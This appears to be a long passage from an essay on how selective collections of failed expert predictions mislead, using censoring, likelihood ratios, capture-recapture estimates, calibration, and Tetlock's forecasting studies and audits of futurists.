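Open-ended promises, by contrast, can be proved right but never wrong. The Montana newspaper reported that Thomas Edison expected people to fly one day, though not with ordinary balloons or imitation wings. The first part of that forecast set no date by which it had to come true. A list of settled cases would therefore include only the undated dismissals that failed and the undated promises that came true, so comparing the two would make the optimists look wise regardless of their judgement.

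A proof can settle a dismissal in the expert's favour, as Lindemann's did. So can a deadline. Wilbur Wright's remark that men would not fly for fifty years would have come true in 1951 if nobody had flown by then. A dismissal can also be settled if supporters of the dismissed claim have said exactly what people should observe. Blondlot had described what his rays did to a spark and a screen, so Wood could test them. If Blondlot had said only that an undiscovered ray existed somewhere, physicists could have argued about it for much longer.

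Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while most of the patients are still alive. They don't yet know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look far more deadly than it is. So they keep each patient in the calculation and record how long that person has survived so far. Statisticians call such cases censored. A researcher could treat dismissals the same way, recording when each one was made, whether it still stands and for how long. This would keep the standing dismissals in the data without assuming that they will all prove right, since one made last year has hardly had time to fail.

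How hard people have tried matters as well as how long the dismissal has lasted. If nobody attempts something, nobody will disprove the claim that it can't be done. The records in Paris and London are useful because they show that hundreds of people did try.

### Do cranks pad the denominator?

A sceptic can object that these hundreds of attempts are very weak evidence about expert judgement. La Frainaye did not know what a square root was. Rejecting him took no foresight, and three hundred such rejections don't show how experts treat a serious new idea. Counting them would make experts look much more reliable on difficult questions than they are.

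A Victorian collection shows how one-sided this kind of evidence can be. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan spent decades collecting books by people who thought they had overthrown accepted knowledge, and he reviewed them one by one in *A Budget of Paradoxes*. In *De Morgan's A Budget of Paradoxes*, Rice (2024) counts 270 publications, more than fifty of them on squaring the circle. The most persistent author was James Smith, a retired Liverpool merchant who insisted that π was exactly 3⅛ and published De Morgan's private letters to him. De Morgan wanted to show such people "in the swarm", so that each one's certainty would undermine the others'.

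De Morgan defended the fairness of his examples by saying that "no selection at all has been made". He had included every book of the kind in his own library, and he had bought them by chance at auctions, received them for review or accepted them from friends who were throwing them out. That is a better method than asking the public for failures. But he left out Copernicus and Galileo because everybody knew about them, although he admitted that a complete list would have included them. His book is thus nearly the opposite of *The Experts Speak*, since it consists mostly of challengers who were wrong and omits the two best-known ones who were right.

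The sceptic's objection is largely correct, and the best reply is to change what gets counted. A researcher who wants to know how often experts wrongly call something impossible should count each dismissed idea once, however many people challenged the verdict. The Academy's 300 memoirs then count as one correct dismissal. Trisecting the angle, which Pierre Wantzel proved impossible in 1837, is a second, and perpetual motion is a third. The 575 British applications all concern perpetual motion, so they add nothing to the count. Likewise, Kelvin, Newcomb and everyone else who doubted flight count as one overturned dismissal.

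Counted this way, the archives produce far fewer correct dismissals than their size suggests. They were also easy to find, because circle squaring and perpetual motion are famous for how many people attempted them. They are therefore no more a random sample of dismissals than the entries in *The Experts Speak*. They do show that experts have been confidently right that something was impossible, sometimes long before they could prove it, and that collections leave such cases out. To estimate fairly how often dismissals were right, a researcher would need to draw files at random from a patent office's archive, including those on ordinary devices such as pumps and ploughs.

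The cranks belong in the count for other purposes. A patent examiner with a letter from an unknown inventor needs to know how the ideas in such letters usually turn out, and most of the letters come from people like La Frainaye. But an investor considering an engineer's partly working prototype needs to know how other such prototypes turned out.

Researchers who want to exclude cranks have to decide who they were. If they decide after the event, they will label everyone who failed a crank and no one who succeeded. De Morgan proposed a test that works in advance. Before listening to a great discovery, he wanted to see that its author had learned what others had already done on the subject. He thought that this would dispose of "twenty-nine cases out of thirty", and that the thirtieth was worth hearing. He gave no count to support the figure, but the test is sensible. The Wrights would have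 passed it, since they had studied earlier gliders and were in touch with Chanute, and the War Department could have found that out by asking.

The test doesn't remove every failed attempt from the Academy's files either. One examiner noted in 1717 that a memoir's author knew geometry, and Clerget could carry out long calculations correctly, but their solutions were also wrong.

### What a dismissal rests on

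Dismissals also differ in how they could turn out to be wrong, which depends on the reasons behind them.

| What the dismissal rests on | What could overturn it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | An error in the proof | Squaring the circle, since 1882 |
| Well-tested physical law | Evidence that the law fails or does not cover the case | Perpetual motion, since about 1850 |
| Failed tests of a reported effect | A test that other laboratories can repeat | N-rays, cold fusion |
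| Present engineering or knowledge | New materials, designs or discoveries | Flight in 1901, atomic power in 1933, a full set of blood tests from one drop |

Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence that a dismissal was right, but it covers only the exact question. Lindemann's result rules out squaring the circle exactly with compass and straightedge, but people can still construct a square whose area is right to ten decimal places. They can also trisect an angle if they are allowed to put two marks on the ruler.

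Cold fusion, the idea that atomic nuclei can join and release energy at around room temperature, shows why the second and third rows need to be separate. Seymore notes that in 2000 an American appeals court upheld the Patent Office's rejection of a cold fusion device. Such a device would not break the law of conservation of energy, because nuclei do release energy when they join. Physicists reject it mainly because other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the results that two chemists announced in 1989, and because nuclei repel each other strongly at low temperatures. Those are good reasons, but a repeatable experiment would be enough to overturn them, whereas a working perpetual motion machine would also overturn much of physics.

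The famous blunders mostly belong in the last row. The dismissals of flight and atomic power relied on what people could build or knew at the time, and a new design or discovery made them obsolete, so it is a mistake to cite them against a dismissal in the first two rows. American Heritage suggests that inventors of perpetual motion machines reasoned this way. Between about 1825 and 1910 they saw steam power, sewing machines, horseless carriages and finally aeroplanes, so it seemed reasonable to expect that water would one day run uphill by itself. Those successes showed that engineers could overcome practical obstacles, but none involved getting more energy out of a machine than went in.

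Experts can mistake an engineering limit for a physical one, as Newcomb did with his law about size and weight. One way to check is to ask whether the objection would still hold if the inventor had perfect materials and unlimited skill. A perpetual motion machine would still produce no surplus energy, but a flying machine with a lighter engine and better wings would fly.

The check has to use what people knew at the time. In 1775 the Academy had neither Lindemann's proof nor the law of conservation of energy, so its dismissals had less support than the same statements would have today. Its evidence was a long run of failed attempts, some partial results and the agreement of nearly every competent mathematician.

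## Calculating what a selected list can show

A short calculation shows how badly a collection can mislead readers by leaving out correct dismissals. Nobody has measured the quantities it uses, so the figures in the worked examples are invented unless they are credited to a named source.

Let f be the share of all dismissals that events later overturn. Let s1 be the chance that an overturned dismissal enters a collection, and s0 the chance that a standing one does. The share of failures in the collection is then

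f·s1 / (f·s1 + (1 − f)·s0)

Suppose that a compiler finds half of the dismissals that events overturned (s1 = 0.5) and includes one in a thousand of those that still stand (s0 = 0.001), perhaps by mistake. If events overturned 2% of 10,000 expert dismissals, the list would contain 100 of the 200 overturned dismissals and about ten of the 9,800 standing ones, so 91% of its entries would be failures. If events overturned 20%, the list would contain 1,000 failures and eight standing dismissals, and the share would be 99%. Experts were wrong ten times as often in the second case, but both lists make them look almost always wrong.

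The second list is much longer, but a reader can't distinguish the two groups by length alone, because experts who were wrong a fifth of the time and made only 1,100 dismissals would also produce a list of about 110 entries.

Someone who knew s1 and s0 exactly could calculate f from a long list. The odds of failure in the list equal the odds among all dismissals times s1/s0, which is 500 here. If a list has ten failures for every standing dismissal, f is about 2% when s1/s0 is 500, 17% when it is 50, and 0.2% when it is 5,000. Nobody knows this ratio for a real collection even to within a factor of ten. If the compiler includes no standing dismissals, every entry is a failure whatever the value of f. That value also depends on when it is measured, because a claim that something will never happen can be disproved later but never confirmed.

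A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single case supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader draws one dismissal at random from everything experts have said, and events overturned it. That result is ten times as probable if f is 20% as if it is 2%. If the reader instead draws an entry from the compiler's list and it is a failure, the ratio is only 99 to 91, or about 1.09. The reader would have to draw about 27 entries in a row, all failures, to learn as much as from the one random dismissal.

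### Thirty blunders by useful experts

Experts can make many quotable mistakes and still be worth listening to. Suppose inventors make 1,000 proposals, 100 of them feasible, and experts judge them all.

| | Feasible | Not feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss it | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Experts do not dismiss it | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A proposal has a 10% chance of being feasible before the experts judge it. They dismiss 30% of the feasible proposals and 90% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a dismissal is 1/3. A dismissal therefore lowers the odds that a proposal is feasible from 1:9 to 1:27, which is a chance of 3.6% (30 out of 840). If the experts don't dismiss a proposal, its chance rises to about 44% (70 out of 160). An investor with money for only a few proposals would do much better by listening to these experts than by ignoring them.

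A later compiler would find 30 feasible proposals that experts had dismissed, and could fill a chapter with them. But experts who knew nothing could have wrongly dismissed just as many. If they dismissed 30% of the proposals at random, they would reject 30 of the feasible ones and 270 of the others. Their likelihood ratio would be 1, so a dismissal would leave a proposal's chance of being feasible at 10%. To tell these experts from the useful ones, a reader would need to know how many infeasible proposals each group rejected, and a collection of failures leaves that out.

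Scientific journals provide a real case of about the same size. According to Physics Today, Kyle Siler and his colleagues traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three top-tier journals. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The accepted articles had more citations on average than the 757 published elsewhere. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

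A compiler would list only those 14. But the rejected articles that were published elsewhere outnumbered the accepted ones by twelve to one, so if the editors had chosen at random, all of the top 14 would still have been among the rejected about a third of the time. The 14 rejections are therefore only weak evidence that the editors could not identify the most influential papers.

The higher average for accepted articles is not conclusive either, since a famous journal attracts citations to whatever it prints. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other articles in the journals that eventually published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the median article there. *What does peer review know?* summarises work by the economists Card and DellaVigna, who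 found that even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. Citations measure influence better than truth, but these results suggest that the judges had some ability to predict influence, even though they made 14 embarrassing mistakes.

### Usually right and badly overconfident

In the invented example, the experts were right in 810 of their 840 dismissals, or 96.4%. Suppose they said each time that they were 99.9% certain. If they had been well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, they would have made 0.84 mistakes on average in 840 dismissals. They made 30, about 36 times as many, so they were badly overconfident even though they were usually right.

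Someone who discovers this should raise their estimate of the chance that the proposal is feasible from 0.1% to 3.6%, but still agree with the experts that it will almost certainly fail. People who quote failed forecasts often go much further and treat an expert's overconfidence as a reason to expect the opposite of what the expert said.

Even careful experts can claim too much certainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the chance of an event, they give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the whole probability is

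P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's argument that something is impossible rules it out only if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

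The same formula can account for the 3.6%. Suppose that one in ten of the experts' arguments is flawed, and that 0.1% of the proposals dismissed on sound grounds are feasible, compared with 35% of those dismissed on flawed grounds. The share of all dismissed proposals that are feasible is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 35%, or about 3.6%. Nearly all the errors would come from flawed arguments, such as Newcomb's about size and weight.

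Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. According to one statistical model, the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even this is a minimum for the share of flawed papers, because many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

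When an expert gives an event a 30% chance, a flaw in the argument might mean that the event is either more or less likely than that. At one in a billion there is almost no room below, so nearly any correction raises the figure. For the same reason, someone who is 99.9% sure that a machine will succeed should be less sure.

A more worrying objection is that no argument can rule out its own flaws, so some doubt will always remain. But a second, independent argument can reduce that doubt. If each has a one in ten chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a hundred.

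### What a count gives

A count of errors with no total gives only a minimum number of errors. If a reader confirms that 500 failed forecasts in a book are genuine, then experts have made at least 500 such mistakes, but they may have made 50,000.

Safety agencies face this problem when they rely on reports that people choose to send in. The American system VAERS collects reports of health problems that follow vaccination. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that these reports usually can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs, because the number of people vaccinated is usually not available. The COVID-19 emergency was an exception, since the agency had reliable figures for the doses given. Even with such figures, it is still unclear what share of problems people report. The agency warns that a rise in reporting can make people think that vaccines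 are dangerous. In the formula's terms, s1 may have risen while f stayed the same.

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report incidents confidentially to a similar system. The FAA, the country's aviation regulator, says people should not generally use these reports to work out trends, but the reports may be very effective for identifying hazards. A single report can reveal a confusing instrument, even if pilots rarely misread it. Likewise, a single failed forecast printed with its reasoning can reveal an error in that reasoning, even if forecasters rarely make it.

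### Two collections with sixty entries in common

A reader can compare two collections to estimate how many blunders are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that one compiler has 200 failed forecasts and another has 150, and that 60 appear in both books. The first compiler found 60 of the second one's 150, or 40%. If that compiler found 40% of all quotable blunders, and 40% comes to 200, there must be 500 altogether:

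200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two books contain 290 different blunders between them, so about 210 are in neither.

*Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of such an estimate, which implies a 95% range of roughly 420 to 580 in this example. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small samples, lowers the estimate only slightly, to 497. The range becomes much wider when the lists share few cases. In a real example from the paper, two Cambodian newspapers reported 158 suicides between them in 2012, but only 12 appeared in both. The estimated total was about 540, with a range of 360 to 941 by the paper's recommended method.

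These ranges allow for chance, but they assume that the two lists are independent, meaning that a blunder in one list is no more likely than any other blunder to be in the other list. Compilers of quotations break this assumption whenever they copy from one another, as Cerf and Navasky did with the patent commissioner. If the second compiler took 30 of the 60 shared entries from the first book, then the second compiler's own search found only 120 blunders, 30 of which were also in the first book, and the estimate becomes 200 × 120 / 30, or 800. Copying makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

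Fame has the same effect even if nobody copies. Suppose there are 2,500 quotable blunders, of which 100 are famous and 2,400 are obscure. The first compiler prints 80 famous and 120 obscure blunders, and the second prints 70 famous and 80 obscure. If they work separately, they can be expected to share 56 famous blunders and four obscure ones. The books again have 200 and 150 entries with 60 in common, and the formula again gives 500, a fifth of the true number.

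The estimate would also be too high if the second compiler avoided anything already in the first book, or if one collected blunders about science and the other about politics, because the overlap would be too small. The method also assumes that both compilers were searching the same set of blunders, so a reader who compares a book from 1984 with one from 2010 should leave out forecasts that failed after 1984.

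*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) examines the same problem in counts of police killings. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two lists to estimate how many people the police killed over eight years. It assumed that the lists were independent and estimated 7,427 deaths, including 2,103 that were on neither list. But 26 states had relied entirely on the news media to find deaths for one of the lists, and a killing reported in the news is probably more likely to be on the other list too.

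Two lists alone are not enough to measure how strong such a connection is. Lum and Ball therefore borrowed estimates from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists of killings. In all five countries, most pairs of lists tended to record the same victims. If the American lists resembled them, the police had killed about 10,000 people. The size of the correction depends on whether the comparison with those countries is fair, but it seems clear that the uncorrected estimate is too low. For failed forecasts, a third collection would help measure the connection between the first two if its compiler had not used them.

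Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not give an error rate. It would cover only quotable blunders, because a mistake too dull for any compiler to print could not appear in either book. An error rate also requires the number of correct dismissals. Estimating that number in the same way would require two independent collections of correct dismissals, and hardly anyone compiles them.

### When a small chance matters

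Whether a 3.6% chance of error matters depends on what the error would cost. Suppose that the 1,000 proposals are instead warnings of danger, that 100 of them are true, and that experts dismiss 840, including 30 of the true ones. A precaution costs £1 million and prevents a loss of £100 million, so it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. People who know the experts' record will therefore take the precaution, while those who accept the experts' claim of 99.9% certainty will not. Taking it for all 840 dismissed warnings would cost £840 million and prevent losses of £3 billion.

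If each loss were only £20 million, the same precautions would prevent £600 million of losses, less than they would cost. Everyone could then safely act on the experts' dismissals, even though they are overconfident. With these figures, the overconfidence changes the right decision only when the loss is between 28 and 1,000 times the cost of preventing it.

The philosopher Price (2023) states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that it was too cold for the rubber seals. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management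 said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but this could not settle the disagreement. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%.

Price wrote his essay in response to an editorial in *Nature* that described talk of human extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argues that because wrongly ignoring such a danger would do so much harm, those who want to set it aside need a much stronger case than those who want to take it seriously. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is reasonable in general but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed for disaster are far from tiny. That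 reply depends on how well supported those probabilities are. His principle can justify examining a warning carefully, but it can't establish whether the warning is right.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives another reason to look beyond how often forecasters are right. He describes a trader who expects the market to go up but has bet on its going down. This is consistent because the likely rise would be small, while the unlikely fall could be enormous. If there is a 90% chance of a 1% rise and a 10% chance of a 20% fall, someone who always predicted a rise and invested accordingly would be right nine times out of ten but lose 1.1% on average.

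The gap is widest for events such as wars and market crashes, whose sizes vary enormously. In many statistical models of such events, the average size of those above a high threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, where a lower α means that extreme cases are more common. The average is twice the threshold if α is 2, and nearly eight times the threshold if α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration. Someone who estimates the expected harm by multiplying the threshold by the probability that a loss will pass it will underestimate the harm by the same factor. This criticism is weaker when the question really is yes or no, such as whether anyone can build a flying machine.

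### Rules that are nearly always right

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander (2022) imagined experts who rely on a rule that is right 99.9% of the time. A security guard assumes every noise is the wind, a doctor tells every patient their symptoms are nothing serious, and a futurist says no new invention will change much. Alexander thought a rock with the verdict written on it could replace any of them. They are almost never wrong, but they have stopped looking for the rare robber or cancer they are there to catch.

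Accuracy can be a misleading measure of the experts' judgments on the 1,000 proposals. If not dismissing a proposal counts as calling it feasible, the experts judged 880 correctly. Dismissing every proposal would have been correct for 900, but it would leave each proposal's chance of being feasible at 10%. The experts' judgments are less accurate but more informative, because the proposals they dismissed have a 3.6% chance of being feasible and the rest have a 44% chance.

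Alexander also worried that someone who is already 99.9% sure might ask several experts, hear them all agree and become 99.999% sure, although the experts were only applying the same rule. In the example of the proposals, if a second, equally skilled expert independently dismissed a proposal, the chance that it was feasible would fall from 3.6% to 1.2%. If the second expert merely repeated the first one's opinion, the chance would stay at 3.6%.

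In another of his stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes raise a false alarm, and she punishes them. She promotes the ones who secretly consult a rock and always say that the volcano is not erupting. After five hundred years, all her advisers rely on the rock, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone. The chance of five hundred years without an eruption is about 61% at those odds, so a perfect record is no evidence of skill. The queen created a selection effect by keeping the experts whose forecasts had not yet failed.

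Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, responded to these stories in *Rock is Strong*. He doubted that many such rules are right 99.9% of the time. A rock that rejects perpetual motion machines would never be wrong, but one that rejects every ridiculous-sounding idea would sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to decide which ideas sound ridiculous. Alexander's professional sceptic was wrong about one Covid drug, so to be right 99.9% of the time she would have to write a thousand columns with no other mistake, which would take about ten years at two a week.

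Mowshowitz also argued that the futurist would lose badly if anyone kept score, because the first big change to happen would ruin his results. That depends on the scoring method. Some methods impose an unlimited penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens. The Brier score, which Alexander mentioned, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so one miss adds at most one point to the penalty. On 1,000 questions with a single surprise, always saying 0% gives a total penalty of 1, barely worse than the 0.999 from always saying 0.1%.

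Mowshowitz's best objection concerns false alarms. He estimated that Alexander's doctor would see 160,000 patients in forty years and miss three cancers, one of which nobody could have treated in time. Finding the other two would mean testing 80,000 people for each life saved, and some of those people would have unnecessary treatment. Similarly, if only 2% of hurricane warnings came true, a port that ignored them might be better off than one that kept its ships at home. This is the same calculation as for the 840 warnings. Alexander's stories leave out the drawbacks of taking precautions. But Mowshowitz agreed that the calculation changes greatly if the hurricane stands for something that would kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or an unsafe artificial intelligence.

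He blamed the queen more than her advisers, since she had punished every warning without asking whether it was reasonable. He suggested she work out how often to expect alarms and become suspicious if too many years passed without one. She could also occasionally have someone dump strange-smelling material beside the volcano and see which experts reported it.

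## Using complete records of expert forecasts

Because no calculation can recover correct forecasts that nobody kept, researchers need to choose the forecasters and the questions before anyone knows the answers, and then count every forecast. Few people have tried this with experts, since it takes years and experts have little to gain from taking part. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began such a study in the mid-1980s and published his results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

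### Tetlock's 284 experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience.

Each question described three possible outcomes, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. They might judge whether a government would come out of the next election stronger, weaker or about the same, or whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25% or by something in between. A 0 meant the expert considered the outcome impossible, which avoided later arguments about wording. A later paper, *Long range subjective probability*, notes that the forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Because of these deadlines, a rating of 0 could be proved right as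 well as wrong.

Sources count the forecasts differently. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, a 2019 magazine article by David Epstein, gives 82,361 probability estimates. The second figure is nearly three times the first, probably because each question called for three ratings.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates outcomes that happen from those that don't. Someone who gives every outcome one chance in three is well calibrated, because one outcome in three does happen, but does not discriminate at all. The experts barely beat this strategy, which needs no knowledge of politics. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that the experts did better than undergraduates,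 about as well as professionals answering outside their own field, and much worse than good statistical models.

### How often the impossible happened

According to Epstein's article, events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* puts the second figure at about 27%. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

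These figures have a denominator, so they can show how often dismissals were wrong. The experts' dismissals were right about 85% of the time and were informative. One of the three outcomes happened on each question, so the odds that a randomly chosen outcome would happen were 1:2. A dismissal lowered those odds to 15:85, or about 1:5.7, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. The ratio was almost the same for the useful experts in the invented example of 1,000 proposals, who made thirty quotable blunders. But professionals from other fields forecast about as well as the specialists, so most of the information in the dismissals probably came from general knowledge of politics.

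The Brier score's squared penalties can explain why judgments this informative barely beat equal odds. Suppose an expert gives 100 events no chance and 15 happen. The total penalty is 15. Someone who gave each event one chance in three would have a penalty of about 16.1, and someone who gave each a 15% chance would have about 12.8. The expert loses about two-thirds of the advantage over equal odds that the same knowledge could have brought by claiming certainty.

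LeCompte reports that Tetlock's forecasters gave change too high a probability and the status quo too low a one, and that specialists did so more than professionals from other fields. Collections of failed forecasts consist largely of dismissals, so they give the opposite impression, that experts are slow to expect change. In the interview, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. His study covered at most five years, so it supports only the short-term claim. Dismissals of flight or home computers may be examples of the long-term mistake, but a five-year record can't show whether they are.

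Compilers who work from famous quotations also tend to find more of the experts who forecast worst. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary of one of Tetlock's findings, that the better known forecasters were, the less reliable their guesses tended to be. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. Foxes forecast better. When events went against them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But Tetlock said television producers prefer hedgehogs, because a confident story about a coming coup is more entertaining than a careful account of why nothing much may happen.

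Tetlock's figures describe how experts forecast under particular conditions. Tetlock and colleagues point out that he had to promise the experts anonymity, so they had nothing to gain or lose by being accurate. In a later forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, his team trained its forecasters, kept score and combined their answers. Those forecasters showed very little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters do. But they were different people answering different questions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the scoring.

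Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) recounts another objection, from the economist John Cochrane. He thought that hedgehogs were strong at conditional forecasts, such as what prices will do if a government prints money, and that Tetlock's questions failed to capture this strength. That may be true, but a scorer can mark a conditional forecast only if the condition occurs. Hedgehogs who want credit for such forecasts need to make enough of them for some of the conditions to occur.

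### Questions on which experts agree

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's study but argued on the website Econlib (2005) that it suffered from severe selection bias, because Tetlock had chosen hard and controversial questions. According to his appendix, Tetlock screened each question to avoid bothering the experts with "dumb questions", which Caplan took to mean questions whose answers the typical expert in the field thought obvious. In Caplan's view, Tetlock had shown that experts are overconfident when everything they agree on is left out. Caplan wanted to stop cranks from citing the book as a reason to give creationism and trade protection equal time.

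A complete record of experts' answers can still cover a selected set of questions, and that selection could greatly change the error rate. Suppose that experts make 1,000 dismissals on disputed questions and 150 fail, which is Tetlock's 15%. Suppose they would also make 9,000 dismissals on questions that everyone in the field finds obvious, and nine of those would fail. The error rate for all 10,000 is then 1.6%. The rate for the disputed questions alone is almost ten times higher, even though all the forecasts are genuine and scored the same way.

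Caplan's objection limits what the 15% applies to, but it doesn't excuse the experts, because an expert who called an outcome impossible on a controversial question was ignoring colleagues who disagreed. One of Caplan's readers suggested that the finding was close to a tautology, since experts don't know what is unknown to them. That would explain why the experts were often wrong, but it wouldn't explain why they were so confident in their forecasts.

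The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that Caplan had a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone could test it one day. He added that people generate such theories easily but rarely test them. To test this one, a researcher could ask a panel, before anyone knows the outcomes, which questions have an answer that nearly all its members accept, and then score those questions separately. Asking afterwards would not work, because hindsight would make many answers look obvious. The test would also have to be large, since even 3,000 agreed dismissals without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in a thousand.

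The intelligence agencies' tournament could not provide this test. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, its organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This is a sensible way to identify the best forecasters, since everyone gets the obvious questions right. But it excludes most of the events that experts would call impossible, so the results can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

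Forecasters can also select the questions themselves. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) studied whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions to answer, which ordinary scoring rules ignore. Caplan, for example, usually waits for someone to say something rash and then bets against it. The software engineer Dan Luu notes in his 2022 review, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, that Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets about the future. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and he won because Britain didn't leave until the end of that month. His record includes every bet and shows that he is very good at choosing them, but not how he would do on questions that someone else chose.

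### Scoring old forecasts of technology

Researchers who study technology forecasts usually can't wait thirty years for results, so they score old forecasts instead. This works if they decide which forecasts to include without looking at how those forecasts turned out.

A published list is the easiest complete record to use. In their 1960s book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought likely by the end of the century. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that a 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who reviewed the paper, inferred from Kahn and Wiener's writing that they were 90% to 95% confident. At that level, they should have expected five to ten misses in a hundred, but they had about 55. Even if they were only 70% confident, they would have been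 badly overconfident.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also commissioned an audit because critics of his forecasts about advanced AI had asked how earlier thinkers' forecasts had turned out. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, which reduced the risk of picking people who had happened to be right. Some risk remained because he glanced at a few of their predictions before going ahead, though he says he did not try anyone else and discard the results.

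A small research firm, Arb, collected 475 files of the three men's essays, books and interviews, which covered about a third of their non-fiction. It ignored the fiction, extracted every prediction it could find and paid contractors to help score them. Karnofsky then counted those that looked at least thirty years ahead:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Share correct, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
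|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. An audit of Heinlein's forecasts has to count both his prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and his prediction elsewhere that medicine would have conquered it.

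Arb's collection may overrepresent essays that have aged well, because Arb could use only what it found in digital form and publishers may be more likely to reissue such essays. Mizrahi's samples of scientific theories from modern reference books had a similar problem. Most of the predictions Arb collected also gave no target date, so Arb usually assumed the same time horizon as in the writer's dated predictions.

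Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the results were much worse. He named the six people he left out and gave a reason for each, such as finding no predictions old enough to judge. Of the eight he examined, only three had made enough precise predictions to calculate a meaningful accuracy rate. Patrick Dixon, a business author, was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. To avoid picking out Kaku's worst predictions, Luu scored every prediction in one book from the beginning until he stopped reading somewhere in the middle.

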